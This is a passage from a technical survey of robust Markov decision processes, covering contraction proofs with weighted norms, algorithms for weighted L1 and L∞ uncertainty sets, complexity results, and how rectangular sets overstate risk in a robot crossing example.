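- Tossing a fair coin is worth 2.75 − 2.75 = 0.

Randomising helps for the same reason as in the earlier coin-toss example. Kumar and colleagues show that the optimal robust value x satisfies

Σ_a max(Q(a) − x, 0)^p = σ^p,

where Q(a) is the nominal value of action a and σ is the full penalty. For the two crossings, p = 1 and x = 0, since 3.25 + 2.25 = 5.5. The optimal policy uses only actions whose nominal value exceeds x, with probabilities proportional to (Q(a) − x)^(p−1). For an L1 set this means equal probabilities, and for an L2 set the better actions get more.

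For an L∞ set, q is 1 and ‖π‖₁ is always 1, so randomising brings no benefit. An L∞ ball limits each change separately, so the actions do not share a budget and the set is sa-rectangular.

### Why the robust update converges for any set weights

With a discount factor below 1, the true robust update shrinks errors by at least the factor γ in the ordinary largest-error norm,

‖v‖_∞ = max_s |v(s)|.

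To prove it, take two guesses v₁ and v₂ and a state s, and suppose that the update gives the higher value for v₁. Let a be the best action under v₁, and let p\* be the model that nature would choose against v₂ if the planner took a. Against v₁, nature does at least as much damage as p\* would:

(Tv₁)(s) ≤ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p\*(s′) v₁(s′)

Under v₂, the planner does at least as well as it would by taking a:

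(Tv₂)(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p\*(s′) v₂(s′)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

(Tv₁)(s) − (Tv₂)(s) ≤ γ Σ_s′ p\*(s′) [v₁(s′) − v₂(s′)] ≤ γ ‖v₁ − v₂‖_∞.

The last step holds because an average cannot exceed the largest entry. If v₂ gives the higher value, the same argument works with the two guesses swapped. For s-rectangular sets, the best randomised policy in state s replaces the best action.

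An operator with this property is a contraction. As Chen and Maguluri (2026) explain in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, a contraction in any norm has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application converges to it at a geometric rate. At γ = 0.9, 44 applications reduce any initial error to less than 1 per cent of its original size.

The weights in the uncertainty set affect which model p\* nature chooses, but the proof only requires p\* to be a probability distribution. The guaranteed rate is therefore the same for a hazard weight of 0.25, 1 or 4, even though the three problems have different solutions. The same argument fails when the penalty formula produces negative probabilities, because a sum weighted by them can exceed the largest value being summed.

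The sets that Derman, Geist and Mannor use also lack this protection, so their contraction proof requires the radius of an Lp set over |S| states to be less than (1 − γ) / (γ |S|^(1/q)). With γ = 0.9, 100 states and an L2 set, the limit is about 0.011.

### What error weights do

The largest-error norm treats an error of 1 as equally serious in every state. Some proofs need a norm that treats states differently. Give each state a positive error weight u(s) and define

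‖v‖_u = max_s |v(s)| / u(s).

An error counts for less in a state with a high u. The robust update is a contraction by β < 1 in this norm if, for every state s, action a and model p in U(s,a),

γ Σ_s′ p(s′) u(s′) ≤ β u(s).

The worst-case expected u of the next state, after discounting, must therefore be smaller than the current u. The proof repeats the previous one up to the last step. Since |v₁(s′) − v₂(s′)| is at most u(s′) ‖v₁ − v₂‖_u,

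(Tv₁)(s) − (Tv₂)(s) ≤ γ Σ_s′ p\*(s′) u(s′) ‖v₁ − v₂‖_u ≤ β u(s) ‖v₁ − v₂‖_u,

and dividing by u(s) gives the result.

Error weights work like a change of units. If a planner recorded v(s)/u(s) instead of v(s), each round would still produce the same actions and, after conversion, the same values. Set weights affect the condition indirectly, because they determine which models belong to U(s,a), and a larger set makes the condition harder to satisfy. The worst model in this condition may also differ from the worst model used in planning, because the former maximises the expected error weight while the latter minimises the expected value.

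### Shortest-path problems

In a shortest-path problem, the agent tries to reach a final state at the lowest total cost, usually without discounting. With γ = 1, the ordinary proof shows only that errors do not grow, so any shrinking has to come from the chance that the process ends.

Suppose a process has two states before its final state. State 1 always moves to state 2. State 2 ends the process with a probability that nature can set between 0.5 and 0.7, and otherwise stays in place. The final state has a known value of zero, so it contributes no error. After one update, the error of state 1 equals the previous error of state 2, and the error of state 2 falls to at most half its previous size.

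Choose u(s) as the worst-case expected number of steps to the end. From state 2 this is 1/0.5 = 2, and from state 1 it is 3, so u = (3, 2). For state 1, the expected next u is 2, and 2/3 of the current u. For state 2 it is 0.5 × 2 = 1, or 1/2 of the current u. The larger ratio gives β = 2/3. If both states start with an error of 4, the largest possible errors are:

| Round | State 1 | State 2 | Largest error | Largest rescaled error |
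|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |

Both columns describe the same computation, but the ordinary norm does not fall in the first round, while the rescaled norm falls by at least a third in every round.

This choice of u works whenever the worst-case expected time to the end is finite. Each step brings the process one expected step closer to the end, so the expected next u is at most u(s) − 1. This gives β = 1 − 1/u_max, where u_max is the largest error weight. This choice of u isn't always the best. In this example, u = (4, 2) gives β = 1/2.

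Without discounting, the set weights can prevent convergence. If lower set weights widened the interval so that the process might end from state 2 with a probability of only 0.1, the expected times would rise to (11, 10) and β to about 0.91. If the interval included zero, nature could keep the process in state 2 forever, and the error there would never have to shrink, whatever the choice of u. With γ below 1, convergence would still hold for the same set.

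Another proof avoids rescaling by considering several updates at once. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) describes a non-robust version. If the process ends within m steps with probability at least ρ from any state, m updates together shrink the largest error by a factor of 1 − ρ. In the two-state example, m is 2 and ρ is 0.5. The paper credits Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis with showing that this holds when every policy is proper, meaning it eventually reaches the end with probability one.

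*Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves a one-round contraction for a robust problem with a different rescaling. The proof sorts states into layers so that every action has some chance of moving to a lower layer. States in layer k get the error weight 1 − p_min^(2k), where p_min is the smallest transition probability. With m layers, the factor is

(1 − p_min^(2m−1)) / (1 − p_min^(2m)).

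*Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) uses nearly the same construction without an uncertainty set. These error weights require only p_min and the layers, but the guarantee they give can be very weak. If the end counts as the first layer, the two-state example has three layers and a smallest probability of 0.3, so the factor is about 0.998, compared with 0.667 for the expected-time weights on the same updates. A weak guarantee is a poor indication of how quickly the iteration will actually converge.

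Improper policies require methods other than weighted norms. Suppose waiting gives a reward of 0 and leaving gives a reward of −1, with no discounting. The Bellman equation for the waiting state is v = max(v, −1), which holds for every v ≥ −1. A contraction has at most one fixed point, so no choice of weights can make this Bellman operator a contraction. In *Robust Shortest Path Planning and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming*, Bertsekas (2016) analyses worst-case path problems using a theory that requires only some policies to be contractive. He examines when the equation has a unique solution and when versions of the classical algorithms find it.

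### Why error weights cannot favour dangerous states

The condition on the next state's u prevents u from being used as a safety setting, with small values at dangerous states to make the solution more accurate there. A small u(s) makes an error at s count for more in the norm, so a contraction in that norm would seem to promise greater accuracy at s.

Let γ = 0.9, and suppose that a dangerous state moves only to ordinary states with u = 1. If the dangerous state has u = 0.5, the required factor is

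0.9 × 1 / 0.5 = 1.8,

and the proof fails. An error of 1 in the ordinary states can become an error of 0.9 in the dangerous state, whatever units the planner uses to record it. For a factor below 1, the dangerous state needs a u above 0.9.

Even a permissible value, such as u = 0.95, does not improve the guarantee. The factor is then about 0.947. If every state starts with an error of at most 1, the error in the dangerous state after ten rounds is guaranteed to be at most 0.58, compared with 0.35 under the ordinary norm. The choice of norm does not affect the actual error, because the updates are the same.

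A large u at a dangerous state also has a limit, and set weights affect it. Suppose that the loading bay, the goal and the neutral state all have u = 1, and the hazard has a higher u. If the worst-case probability of the hazard is h, the condition at the bay requires

0.9 · (1 − h + h · u_hazard) < 1.

With uniform set weights and a budget of 0.1, h is 0.10 and u_hazard has to be below 2.11. Lowering the hazard's set weight to 0.25 raises h to 0.13 and lowers the limit to about 1.85.

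A planner that stores a separate value for each state can get accurate values in dangerous states by running more rounds. If there are too many states for this, the planner fits a simpler function instead, and the weights in the fitting loss determine where that function fits well. The weights can therefore change the computed policy even though the planning problem stays the same.

Yang, Lim and Lee (2026), in *Contraction-Aligned Analysis of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization with Weighted L_p-Norm*, study such a loss for ordinary MDPs. They measure how far a fitted function is from satisfying a smoothed Bellman equation, using weights that multiply the errors and sum to one. Their guaranteed contraction factor over n state-action pairs is

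γ · n^(1/p) · (w_max / w_min)^(1/p),

where these w are weights on errors, not set weights. With γ = 0.9, 100 pairs, a largest weight ten times the smallest and squared errors (p = 2), the factor is about 28, so the bound is useless. It drops below 1 only when p exceeds about 66, compared with about 44 for equal weights. A high p makes the loss behave more like the largest-error norm. Weighting the fit toward dangerous states is still possible, but the convergence guarantee gets weaker as the weights become more unequal.

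### Costs without an upper limit

The ordinary largest-error norm also fails when costs can grow indefinitely. Suppose n vehicles are waiting at the loading bay and each costs 1 per step. The total cost grows with n, so a starting guess of zero is infinitely far from the solution in this norm. A guarantee that the error shrinks by 10 per cent is then useless, because the error could still be infinite.

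Dividing by a u that grows with the queue makes the error finite. Let u(n) = n + 10 and γ = 0.9, and suppose that in the worst case the queue grows by an expected 0.5 vehicles per step. The condition is

0.9 · (n + 10.5) ≤ β · (n + 10).

The hardest case is an empty queue, which gives β = 0.945. Any constant above 4.5 would work in place of 10. If lower set weights let nature raise the expected growth to 2 vehicles, the constant would have to exceed 18. If nature could double the queue at every step, the expected cost would grow by a factor of 1.8 per step after discounting, so the worst-case total would be infinite and no u could satisfy the condition.

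Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, cite work by Lippman (1975), Wessels (1977) and van Nunen and Wessels (1978) among the sources of this method. Their own problem is not robust. A controller has to act while learning an unknown set of parameters, and its costs grow with the square of its estimates. They choose

u = 1 + ‖m‖² + tr(P),

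where m is the current estimate and tr(P) is the total variance of the remaining uncertainty. An observation moves the estimate and reduces the uncertainty, and the two effects cancel exactly on average. The expected next u therefore equals the current u for every action, and β is just the discount factor.

The cancellation requires the random part of each observation to have exactly the assumed variance. If nature could raise this variance by a fraction ε without changing the controller's update rule, the expected next u could be up to 1 + ε times the current u. The proof would then require γ(1 + ε) < 1, which at γ = 0.9 limits the extra variance to about 11 per cent.

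A single number β is sometimes too crude, for example when the discount factor varies with an outside condition such as the state of the economy. *Unbounded Markov Dynamic Programming with Weighted Supremum Norm Perov Contractions* (2023) handles this case by measuring a separate rescaled error for each condition and replacing β with a matrix that describes how the errors affect one another. The iteration converges if the powers of this matrix shrink to zero.

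### Average reward and seminorms

Some systems run indefinitely, and their operators care about the average reward per step. The robust Bellman equation for a fixed policy π is then

g + v(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + min_{p ∈ U(s,a)} Σ_s′ p(s′) v(s′) ],

where g is the worst-case average reward and v(s) measures the advantage of starting in s. Adding 5 to every v(s) adds 5 to both sides, so the equation determines v only up to a constant. An error of 5 in every state therefore never shrinks, and no norm can make the update a contraction. Error weights cannot help either. In the state with the lowest u, the expected next u is at least as large as the current one, and there is neither a discount nor a final state to reduce it.

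The solution is to ignore constant errors. The span,

sp(v) = max_s v(s) − min_s v(s),

is a seminorm: it behaves like a norm except that it is zero for every constant vector. (Half the span was also the penalty for a uniform L1 set. There it measured how much nature could take away, and here it measures the error of a guess.)

Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal (2025), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, claim that the robust update for a fixed policy contracts the span in every round. They assume that, under every model in the set, the process can get from any state to any other and does not settle into a fixed cycle. They show that several rounds together contract the span, but then invalidly infer that each round does.

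A three-state process provides a counterexample. State 1 always moves to state 2, state 2 always moves to state 3, and state 3 moves to state 1 or 2 with equal probability. This process satisfies the assumption, and the uncertainty set can contain only this model. If the initial errors are (0, 1, 0), the errors after one round are (1, 0, 0.5), so the span is still 1. Three rounds at least halve the span, whatever the initial errors.

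A different seminorm restores the contraction in each round. Write P for the update of the errors in this process and let c = 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26. Define

‖x‖_H = max { sp(x), c · sp(Px), c² · sp(P²x) }.

The norm ‖x‖_H combines the current span with the spans one and two rounds ahead, giving later spans more weight. One update moves each term one place forward. The new last term is c² · sp(P³x), which is at most c²/2 · sp(x) = sp(x)/c. Hence ‖Px‖_H ≤ ‖x‖_H / c, so each round reduces the error to at most about 0.79 times its previous size.

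In *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025) also construct a special seminorm, for the harder case in which the planner chooses the best action and nature chooses the worst model. The seminorm has to cover every sequence of policies and models that might arise during the iteration. They limit the size of the uncertainty set and assume that, whichever policies the nominal process follows, the states it can reach from different starting points overlap enough over a fixed number of steps. Adding a constant to every value doesn't change the seminorm, so their learning algorithm subtracts the value of one reference state and action after each round to keep the values from drifting.

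The limit on the set's size is necessary because nature could otherwise remove the overlap. In the three-state process, if low set weights let nature always send state 3 to state 1, the process would cycle through the three states forever, and the errors would move from state to state without shrinking.

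## When can a weighted robust problem be solved, and at what cost in pessimism?

Each update of the robust Bellman equation requires the worst model in U(s,a) for every state and action. For weighted norm balls, a planner can find this model quickly and exactly, without the negative probabilities that the penalty formula allows. This is possible because, in a rectangular set, the model chosen for one state and action does not restrict the choice for any other. But this also allows the worst models to occur everywhere at once, so a long plan can look far more dangerous than the data suggest.

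### Filling the boxes of a weighted L∞ set

A weighted L∞ set gives each successor i its own lower limit l_i and upper limit h_i. The worst case takes three steps to find:

1. Give every successor its lower limit.
2. Sort the successors by value, lowest first.
3. Pour the remaining probability into the first successor until it reaches its upper limit, then into the next, until the total is one.

For the robot at the loading bay, with a hazard weight of 4 and an L∞ budget of 0.05, the probability limits are 0.65 to 0.75 for the goal, 0.20 to 0.30 for the neutral state and 0.0375 to 0.0625 for the hazard. The lower limits add up to 0.8875, which leaves 0.1125 to distribute. Adding 0.025 to the hazard brings it to its upper limit. The other 0.0875 goes to the neutral state, and the goal stays at its lower limit. The result is (0.65, 0.2875, 0.0625), the worst case given earlier for this set.

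No other model in the set can do more damage. Zhong and Ye show that, for every k, the k lowest-valued successors together receive

min { h_1 + … + h_k , 1 − (l_{k+1} + … + l_S) },

where S is the number of successors, numbered from the lowest value up. The first term is the most that these k successors can hold, and the second is what remains when all the others are at their lower limits. No model in the set can give them more than either.

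The procedure uses the values only to rank the successors, so two value functions with the same ranking have the same worst-case distribution. Each round therefore needs only one sort for all states and actions, followed by a single pass through the successors of each state-action pair. The uniform L1 ball has the same property.

### Following the budget in a weighted L1 set

With unequal weights in an L1 set, ranking the successors by value is not enough to determine nature's worst-case transfers. In the earlier four-successor example, the values are (2.9, 0.9, 1.5, 0) and the weights are (1, 1, 2, 2). Nature first transfers probability from successor 1 to successor 2, which lowers the expected value by 1.00 per unit of budget, compared with 0.97 for a transfer from 1 to 4. If successor 2 is worth 1.1 instead of 0.9, the ranking stays the same, but a transfer from 1 to 2 lowers the expected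 value by only 0.90 per unit, so nature transfers to successor 4 first.

Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann's method of 2018 and 2021 follows the worst case as the budget grows from zero:

1. Start at the nominal model.
2. List the possible transfers with the loss each causes per unit of budget. For a transfer from successor j to successor i this is normally (z_j − z_i) / (w_i + w_j), as before. If j has already received extra probability, the refund of w_j changes the rate to (z_j − z_i) / (w_i − w_j), provided that w_i is larger.
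3. Sort the list by rate, highest first.
4. Work down the list, skipping any transfer that is not available at that point. Carry out each of the others until the donor is empty or, in the refund case, back at its nominal probability.
5. Stop when the budget runs out.

One pass is enough because nature always uses its most damaging transfer first, so the loss per unit of budget never rises. In the example, the transfer from 1 to 4 is second on the list at 0.97, but by then successor 1 has no probability left, so the method skips to the refund transfer from 2 to 4, at 0.90. The output is a piecewise linear curve that gives the worst-case value for every budget.

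The drawback is the length of the list, which can include every pair of successors. With 100 successors there are 4,950 pairs.

### Putting a price on the budget

Zhong and Ye avoid the pairs by giving the budget a price λ per unit. Nature then has no limit on its spending but pays for what it uses. A unit of probability at successor i can stay there, at value z_i, or move to successor j, at a total of

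z_j + λ(w_i + w_j).

The best destination is the j with the lowest z_j + λw_j, whichever successor the probability comes from. Nature can therefore find this j once and then check, for each i, whether moving probability from i to j is better than leaving it at i.

With no penalty on changing the transition probabilities, nature moves all the probability to the lowest-valued successor. As the penalty rises, the total weighted change shrinks. The algorithm raises the penalty until the change first fits the budget, then mixes the solutions just below and just above that penalty to use the whole budget.

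In the four-successor example, the solution changes when the penalty per unit of budget is 0.30, 0.375, 0.90 or 1.00, which are the rates of loss in the four stages described earlier. Suppose the budget is 0.5. When the penalty is just above 0.90, nature moves successor 1's probability of 0.2 to successor 2, which uses 0.4 of budget. When it is just below 0.90, nature moves the 0.2 to successor 4 instead, which uses 0.6. An even mixture of these two solutions uses 0.5 and gives the worst case (0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3), with an expected value of 0.81.

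With S successors, the solution changes at no more than 2S − 1 values of the Lagrange multiplier, or 199 values for 100 successors. Sorting these values takes time proportional to S log S. If several actions have the same weights, the planner can reuse the sorted values, so each further action needs only one pass. The method also works when some weights are zero.

### One budget shared among actions

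The actions in a state share one budget in an s-rectangular set, so the planner can't treat them separately. In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) fix a target value θ and compute the smallest budget nature needs to bring each action's value down to θ. If these budgets add up to more than the shared budget, θ is too low. They find the correct value by bisection.

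The two loading-bay crossings from the previous section are worth 3.25 and 2.25, and each unit of budget used on a crossing lowers its value by 55. Lowering both to zero takes 3.25/55 + 2.25/55 = 0.1, which is the whole shared budget. The state is therefore worth 0, the same value the penalty formula gives.

Let K be the total number of state-action pairs. For one update of every state, and leaving out a factor for the required accuracy, the costs grow as follows:

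| Method | Operations per update |
|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | K·S |
| Weighted L1, target-value method | K·S·log S |
| Weighted L1, following the budget | K·S²·log S |
| Weighted L2, target-value method | K·S² |
| General-purpose interior-point solver | K³ |

These results require positive weights, a positive budget and a measure of change that is convex and additive across actions. Robust planning with a weighted L1 set then takes only a logarithmic factor more computation than ordinary planning.

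In tests by Ho and colleagues, their new method computed one L1 update 10 to 430 times faster than three commercial solvers and up to 30 times faster than their older method. The largest reported speedups, up to 1,500 times, were for the inner problem of finding one action's smallest budget. The gap is smaller for the complete update because the commercial solvers can use a more efficient formulation of it. All the L1 tests used uniform weights, so only the operation counts support the claim that the method is fast with unequal weights.

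*Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* reports a prototype that handles much larger models, with a million states, in under a minute. It saves time by never writing out the full game, in which every extreme choice available to nature would be a separate move. A model of that size has to be sparse, because a full transition table for a million states would have a trillion entries for each action.

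### Exact solutions and what they assume

Repeated updates approach the robust values but may never reach them. For most planning, an error in the sixth decimal place is harmless, but an exact method can also list every optimal action, including ties.

The standard exact method is robust policy iteration. It starts with any policy, computes the policy's worst-case values, switches each state to the action that is best under those values, and repeats until nothing changes. This takes at most (K − S)·T rounds, where T is the smallest whole number with γ^T < (1 − γ)/2. The proof uses each action's shortfall, which is how much worse it is than the best action in its state, measured at the optimal values. If the largest shortfall in the current policy is g, the policy's values are at most g/(1 − γ) below the optimum. Each round multiplies this distance by at most γ, so after T rounds it is below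 g/2. Any policy that still used the action with shortfall g would be at least g below the optimum, so no later policy uses it. Every T rounds therefore eliminate at least one suboptimal action, and there are at most K − S of these.

*On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets* proves a bound of this order for every closed sa-rectangular set, so the bound applies to all the weighted sets in this survey. The theorem bounds only the number of rounds and assumes a method for computing a fixed policy's worst-case values exactly.

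That step is itself a decision problem, with nature as the only decision maker. Zhong and Ye solve it by alternately computing the values for nature's current choices and updating those choices with the algorithms above. Their bounds are strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the size of the model, not on how many digits its probabilities have.

| sa-rectangular set | Exact solution at a fixed discount factor |
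|---|---|
| Uniform L1, or any interval set, including weighted L∞ | (K − S + 1)·(S⁴ + K·S) operations |
| Weighted L1, or Wasserstein | (K − S + 1)·(S⁷ + K·S·log S) operations |
| Any set defined by linear inequalities | polynomial time, but no known strongly polynomial method |
| Lp ball with a whole number p of 2 or more | at least as hard as comparing sums of p-th roots |

The first two rows assume known rewards and rational input. The bound rises from S⁴ to S⁷ because the ranking property no longer holds with unequal L1 weights. When only the ranking matters, the quantity that tracks nature's remaining error can pass through at most 2S − 3 different orders of magnitude. With unequal weights, the proof limits this number only to a multiple of S⁴. These are upper bounds on the work, and there is no evidence that a weighted problem with 100 states takes a million times as long as an unweighted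 one.

The theorems assume a fixed discount factor, which is important because T grows quickly as γ approaches 1. T is 29 for γ = 0.9, 528 for γ = 0.99 and 7,598 for γ = 0.999, so the theorems guarantee much less for a robot that plans thousands of steps ahead. Zhong and Ye also show that an efficient linear program covering all discount factors at once would give a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games. Whether such an algorithm exists is a long-standing open problem in computer science.

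For a fixed discount factor, Zhong and Ye construct a single linear program whose solutions are exactly the robust values and all the optimal policies. The robust Bellman equation can't be written directly as linear constraints because it multiplies two unknowns, the values and nature's probabilities, and because it requires a condition to hold for at least one action, which makes the solution set nonconvex. Zhong and Ye instead write every round of policy iteration as linear constraints, and give earlier rounds enormously larger coefficients in the objective so that the rounds take effect in the right order. Even for 20 state-action pairs and γ = 0.9, the program contains 581 copies of the constraints, and its largest coefficient is of the order of W^2903, where W is already huge. The construction proves that such a program exists, but it is impractical for tasks such as planning a robot's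 route.

The other two kinds of set in the table involve old open problems. A strongly polynomial method for all sets with linear inequalities, even one limited to models with one state, would give such a method for linear programming in general. For Lp balls, the difficulty comes from roots. The worst-case loss under an L2 ball involves a square root, so the value of a policy can be a sum of many square roots. Whether a polynomial-time method can decide if such a sum exceeds a given whole number has been an open question since 1976. This affects only exact comparisons with a threshold, and ordinary value iteration can still approximate the answer to any number of digits.

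In general, a robust problem with s-rectangular sets cannot be written as an exact linear program with rational coefficients. Zhong and Ye give a three-state example with γ = 1/2 and rational inputs, yet the optimal value of one state is 2 − √2 and the only optimal policy takes one action there with probability √2 − 1. This is one reason the fast method for shared budgets solves the problem to a stated accuracy.

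### The worst case everywhere at once

Suppose a delivery takes the robot over ten different crossings. Each has an estimated collision probability of 0.01 and an upper limit of 0.06. A collision ends the trip. A rectangular set allows all ten probabilities to be at their upper limits at once, even though each limit may be unlikely on its own.

| Nature's choice | Chance of a collision on the trip | Delivery value needed if a collision costs 100 |
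|---|---|---|
| All ten at the estimate | 0.096 | 10.6 |
| Two at the upper limit | 0.185 | 22.6 |
| All ten at the upper limit | 0.46 | 85.7 |

A delivery with a value of 50 is worth attempting in the first two rows but not in the third, and the rectangular planner does not attempt it.

Whether that refusal is too cautious depends on why the estimates might be wrong. If the errors come from separate small samples, they should partly cancel out. Suppose they are independent and roughly normal, and each upper limit is a fixed number of standard errors above the estimate. The sum of the ten errors then has a standard error only √10 times that of a single crossing, so an equally cautious limit on the total allows an average increase of 0.05/√10 ≈ 0.016 per crossing. The trip's risk is then about 0.23, half the rectangular figure. But if all ten estimates come from the same daylight trials, night-time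 traffic could raise every rate together. In that case the third row is a realistic scenario, and assuming independence would understate the risk.

### Why linking the states makes planning hard

A coupled uncertainty set limits errors jointly across states, so a large error in one state leaves less room for error in others. In general, the Bellman recursion then no longer holds. Ho and colleagues credit Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) with proving that, for general sets, even finding the worst case of a fixed policy is NP-hard.

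A small construction shows why computing the worst case can be hard. It is NP-complete to decide whether a list of linear inequalities in unknowns x_1, …, x_n has a solution in which every unknown is 0 or 1. Suppose a process picks one unknown x_j at random and then faces two gates, passing the first with probability x_j and the second with probability 1 − x_j. It earns a reward of 1 only if it passes both, which has probability x_j(1 − x_j). This is zero only when x_j is 0 or 1. If the unknowns can take any values between 0 and 1 that satisfy the inequalities, the worst-case expected reward is zero exactly when the inequalities have a solution in zeros and ones, so computing the worst case solves the NP-complete problem.

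The construction requires the same unknown to appear at two different gates. In a rectangular set, nature would close every first gate, and the other gates would not matter. The construction also requires the product of two uncertain probabilities. When only rewards are uncertain, as in the sets of Gadot and colleagues, the return is a weighted sum of the unknowns, so coupling causes little difficulty.

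Ho and colleagues also report a 2024 result by Grand-Clément and co-authors that, without restrictions on the rewards, sa-rectangular and s-rectangular sets are essentially the only ones that dynamic programming can handle state by state. Any method for coupled sets therefore has to add something to the state, use a special structure, or work without the usual recursion.

### Coupled sets that remain solvable

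**A limited number of deviations.** In the model that Mannor, Mebel and Xu named "lightning does not strike twice", nature may depart from the nominal model only a limited number of times. One way to plan for this is to add the number of remaining deviations, k, to the state. For k of at least 1,

v(s, k) = max_a min { Σ_s′ p̄(s′) [r + γ v(s′, k)] , min_{p ∈ U(s,a)} Σ_s′ p(s′) [r + γ v(s′, k − 1)] }.

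Nature either uses the estimated model and keeps its k deviations, or uses the worst model in U(s,a) and has k − 1 left. When k is zero, the equation is the ordinary Bellman equation. Allowing two deviations triples the number of states and gives the risk of 0.185 shown in the table for the ten crossings. The inner minimum is the same as before, so set weights and the fast algorithms still apply.

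The equation lets the robot's choice depend on k, which assumes that the robot detects each deviation. But the robot can't tell from one safe crossing whether the collision probability was 0.01 or 0.06. A robot that can't detect deviations may do worse than v(s, k), though the planner can still get a valid bound for it by fixing a policy that ignores k and letting only nature's choices depend on k.

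The limit of two also applies to visits rather than crossings. If the robot uses one crossing ten times and its true rate is 0.06, all ten visits deviate, which exceeds the limit. To count affected crossings instead, the planner would have to remember which ones nature had already changed, and ten crossings give 1,024 possible combinations. Estimated probabilities are also almost never exactly right, so a set that allows errors at only two crossings almost certainly excludes the true model. A more defensible set would allow small errors at every crossing and large ones at two.

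**Factor models.** Ho and colleagues mention sets by Goyal and Grand-Clément (2023) in which a few underlying factors determine all the transition probabilities. Each factor is an uncertain distribution w_i over next states, and each state and action mixes the factors in known proportions u_i(s,a). If nature chooses each factor from its own set W_i, the robust equation is

v(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_i u_i(s,a) · min_{w_i ∈ W_i} w_iᵀv ].

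The proportions are never negative, so the factor that is worst for one state is worst for all of them. This makes the problem easy to solve, but it also means that requiring states to share factors does not reduce pessimism. The robust values are exactly the same as for a rectangular set in which factors are chosen from the same W_i separately for each state and action. For example, if one factor sets the collision rate at all ten crossings and may raise it to 0.06, the worst-case risk is still 0.46. A factor model can still reduce pessimism if it describes each state's plausible errors more accurately than a norm ball does.

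**One norm ball for the whole model.** *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* bounds the errors of all states and actions together with a single Lp ball. This ball is the union of many rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the total radius among the states and actions. A policy's worst case over the ball is therefore its worst case over all divisions. For any given division, the worst case is as easy to compute as before, but searching over the divisions is hard. The paper uses this structure to evaluate fixed policies, not to find the best one.

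The exponent p has a large effect on the result. Take the model in which two crossings rise by 0.05, and choose the radius of each ball so that this model lies exactly on its boundary:

| Limit on the ten increases | Nature's worst choice | Trip risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sum at most 0.10 (L1) | 0.10 at one crossing | 0.187 |
| Root of summed squares at most 0.071 (L2) | 0.022 at every crossing | 0.28 |
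| Largest at most 0.05 (L∞) | 0.05 at every crossing | 0.46 |

The L1 limit lets nature concentrate its errors, and the L2 limit makes it spread them out. The L∞ limit is rectangular, so it bounds each error separately.

**Mixtures of candidate models.** Suppose a planner has five complete models, for example one for each kind of weather or traffic, and each raises the collision rate to 0.06 at a different pair of crossings. If one model must hold for the whole trip, the worst-case risk is 0.185. Using a single mixture of the five throughout can't increase that risk, and an even mixture gives 0.183. But if the model can change from state to state, the worst case uses the most dangerous model at each crossing, and the risk returns to 0.46. The protection offered by the candidate-based sets described earlier, such as those for continuous state spaces, therefore depends heavily on whether one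 candidate must hold for the whole trip.

With a short list of complete models, a fixed policy is easy to evaluate by computing its return under each, but finding the best policy can be hard even with two models. For example, in each of a series of states, one action might give a reward of x_i under the first model and nothing under the second, while the other action does the reverse. Ignoring discounting, which rescaling the rewards can cancel, the best deterministic policy makes the two totals as equal as possible. This is the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with the same sum, which is NP-complete. Randomising would solve this example, but it doesn't work in general.

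### Do weights reduce the pessimism or only move it?

Within one state and action, fitted set weights raise the guaranteed value without losing coverage where the data support a tighter limit on the hazard. In a rectangular set, however, they cannot limit how many states take their worst-case transitions at once.

In the ten-crossing example, to reduce the trip's worst-case risk from 0.46 to 0.185 with weights alone, the planner has to lower every crossing's upper limit from 0.06 to about 0.020. With an L1 budget of 0.1 and a weight of 1 on the other successors, this requires raising the hazard weight from 1 to about 8.8. The total risk then matches that of the two-deviation model, but the weighted set excludes a rate of 0.06 at even one crossing, while the two-deviation model allows it at any two. Only evidence about the errors can show whether it is justified to rule out a large error at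 any crossing, or only large errors at more than two crossings at once.

Shifting caution from some crossings to others hardly changes the total pessimism about a route that uses all ten. Suppose the planner lowers the hazard weight at five suspicious crossings, which raises their limit to 0.10, and raises the weight at the other five, which lowers their limit to 0.02. The average limit is unchanged, and the risk of the whole trip is 0.47, nearly the same as before.

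The shift matters when the robot can choose its route. Suppose it needs only five crossings. With equal limits of 0.06, any five give a worst-case risk of 0.27. With the new weights, the planner picks five unsuspected crossings, each with a limit of 0.02, and reports a worst case of 0.096. If better data support the lower limit, the route is safer. But if the limit is low only because the suspicious crossings used up the planner's allowance for caution, the true risk on that route could still be 0.27.

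## Which robust objective expresses a safety requirement?

The planners described so far maximise worst-case expected return, so they will choose a plan with a greater risk of disaster if its reward is high enough. Many safety requirements don't allow this trade. A rule such as "at most a 5 per cent chance of hitting someone" limits a probability, and whether a plan obeys it depends on both the planner's objective and the uncertainty set.

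### Four objectives and one choice

Let F be the set of forbidden states, and let Pr(reach F) be the probability that a policy π ever enters F under model P. Let C(π, P) be an expected total cost that measures harm separately from reward.

| Objective | Formula | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | max_π min_{P ∈ U} R(π, P) | Expected return is at least the stated value |
| Worst-case hazard probability | min_π max_{P ∈ U} Pr(reach F) | Chance of disaster is at most the stated value |
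| Return under a cost limit d | max_π min_{P ∈ U} R(π, P), subject to max_{P ∈ U} C(π, P) ≤ d | Expected return is at least the stated value and expected cost is at most d |
| Risk measure over models | max_π Risk_P[ R(π, P) ] | Depends on the risk measure and on the probabilities given to the models |

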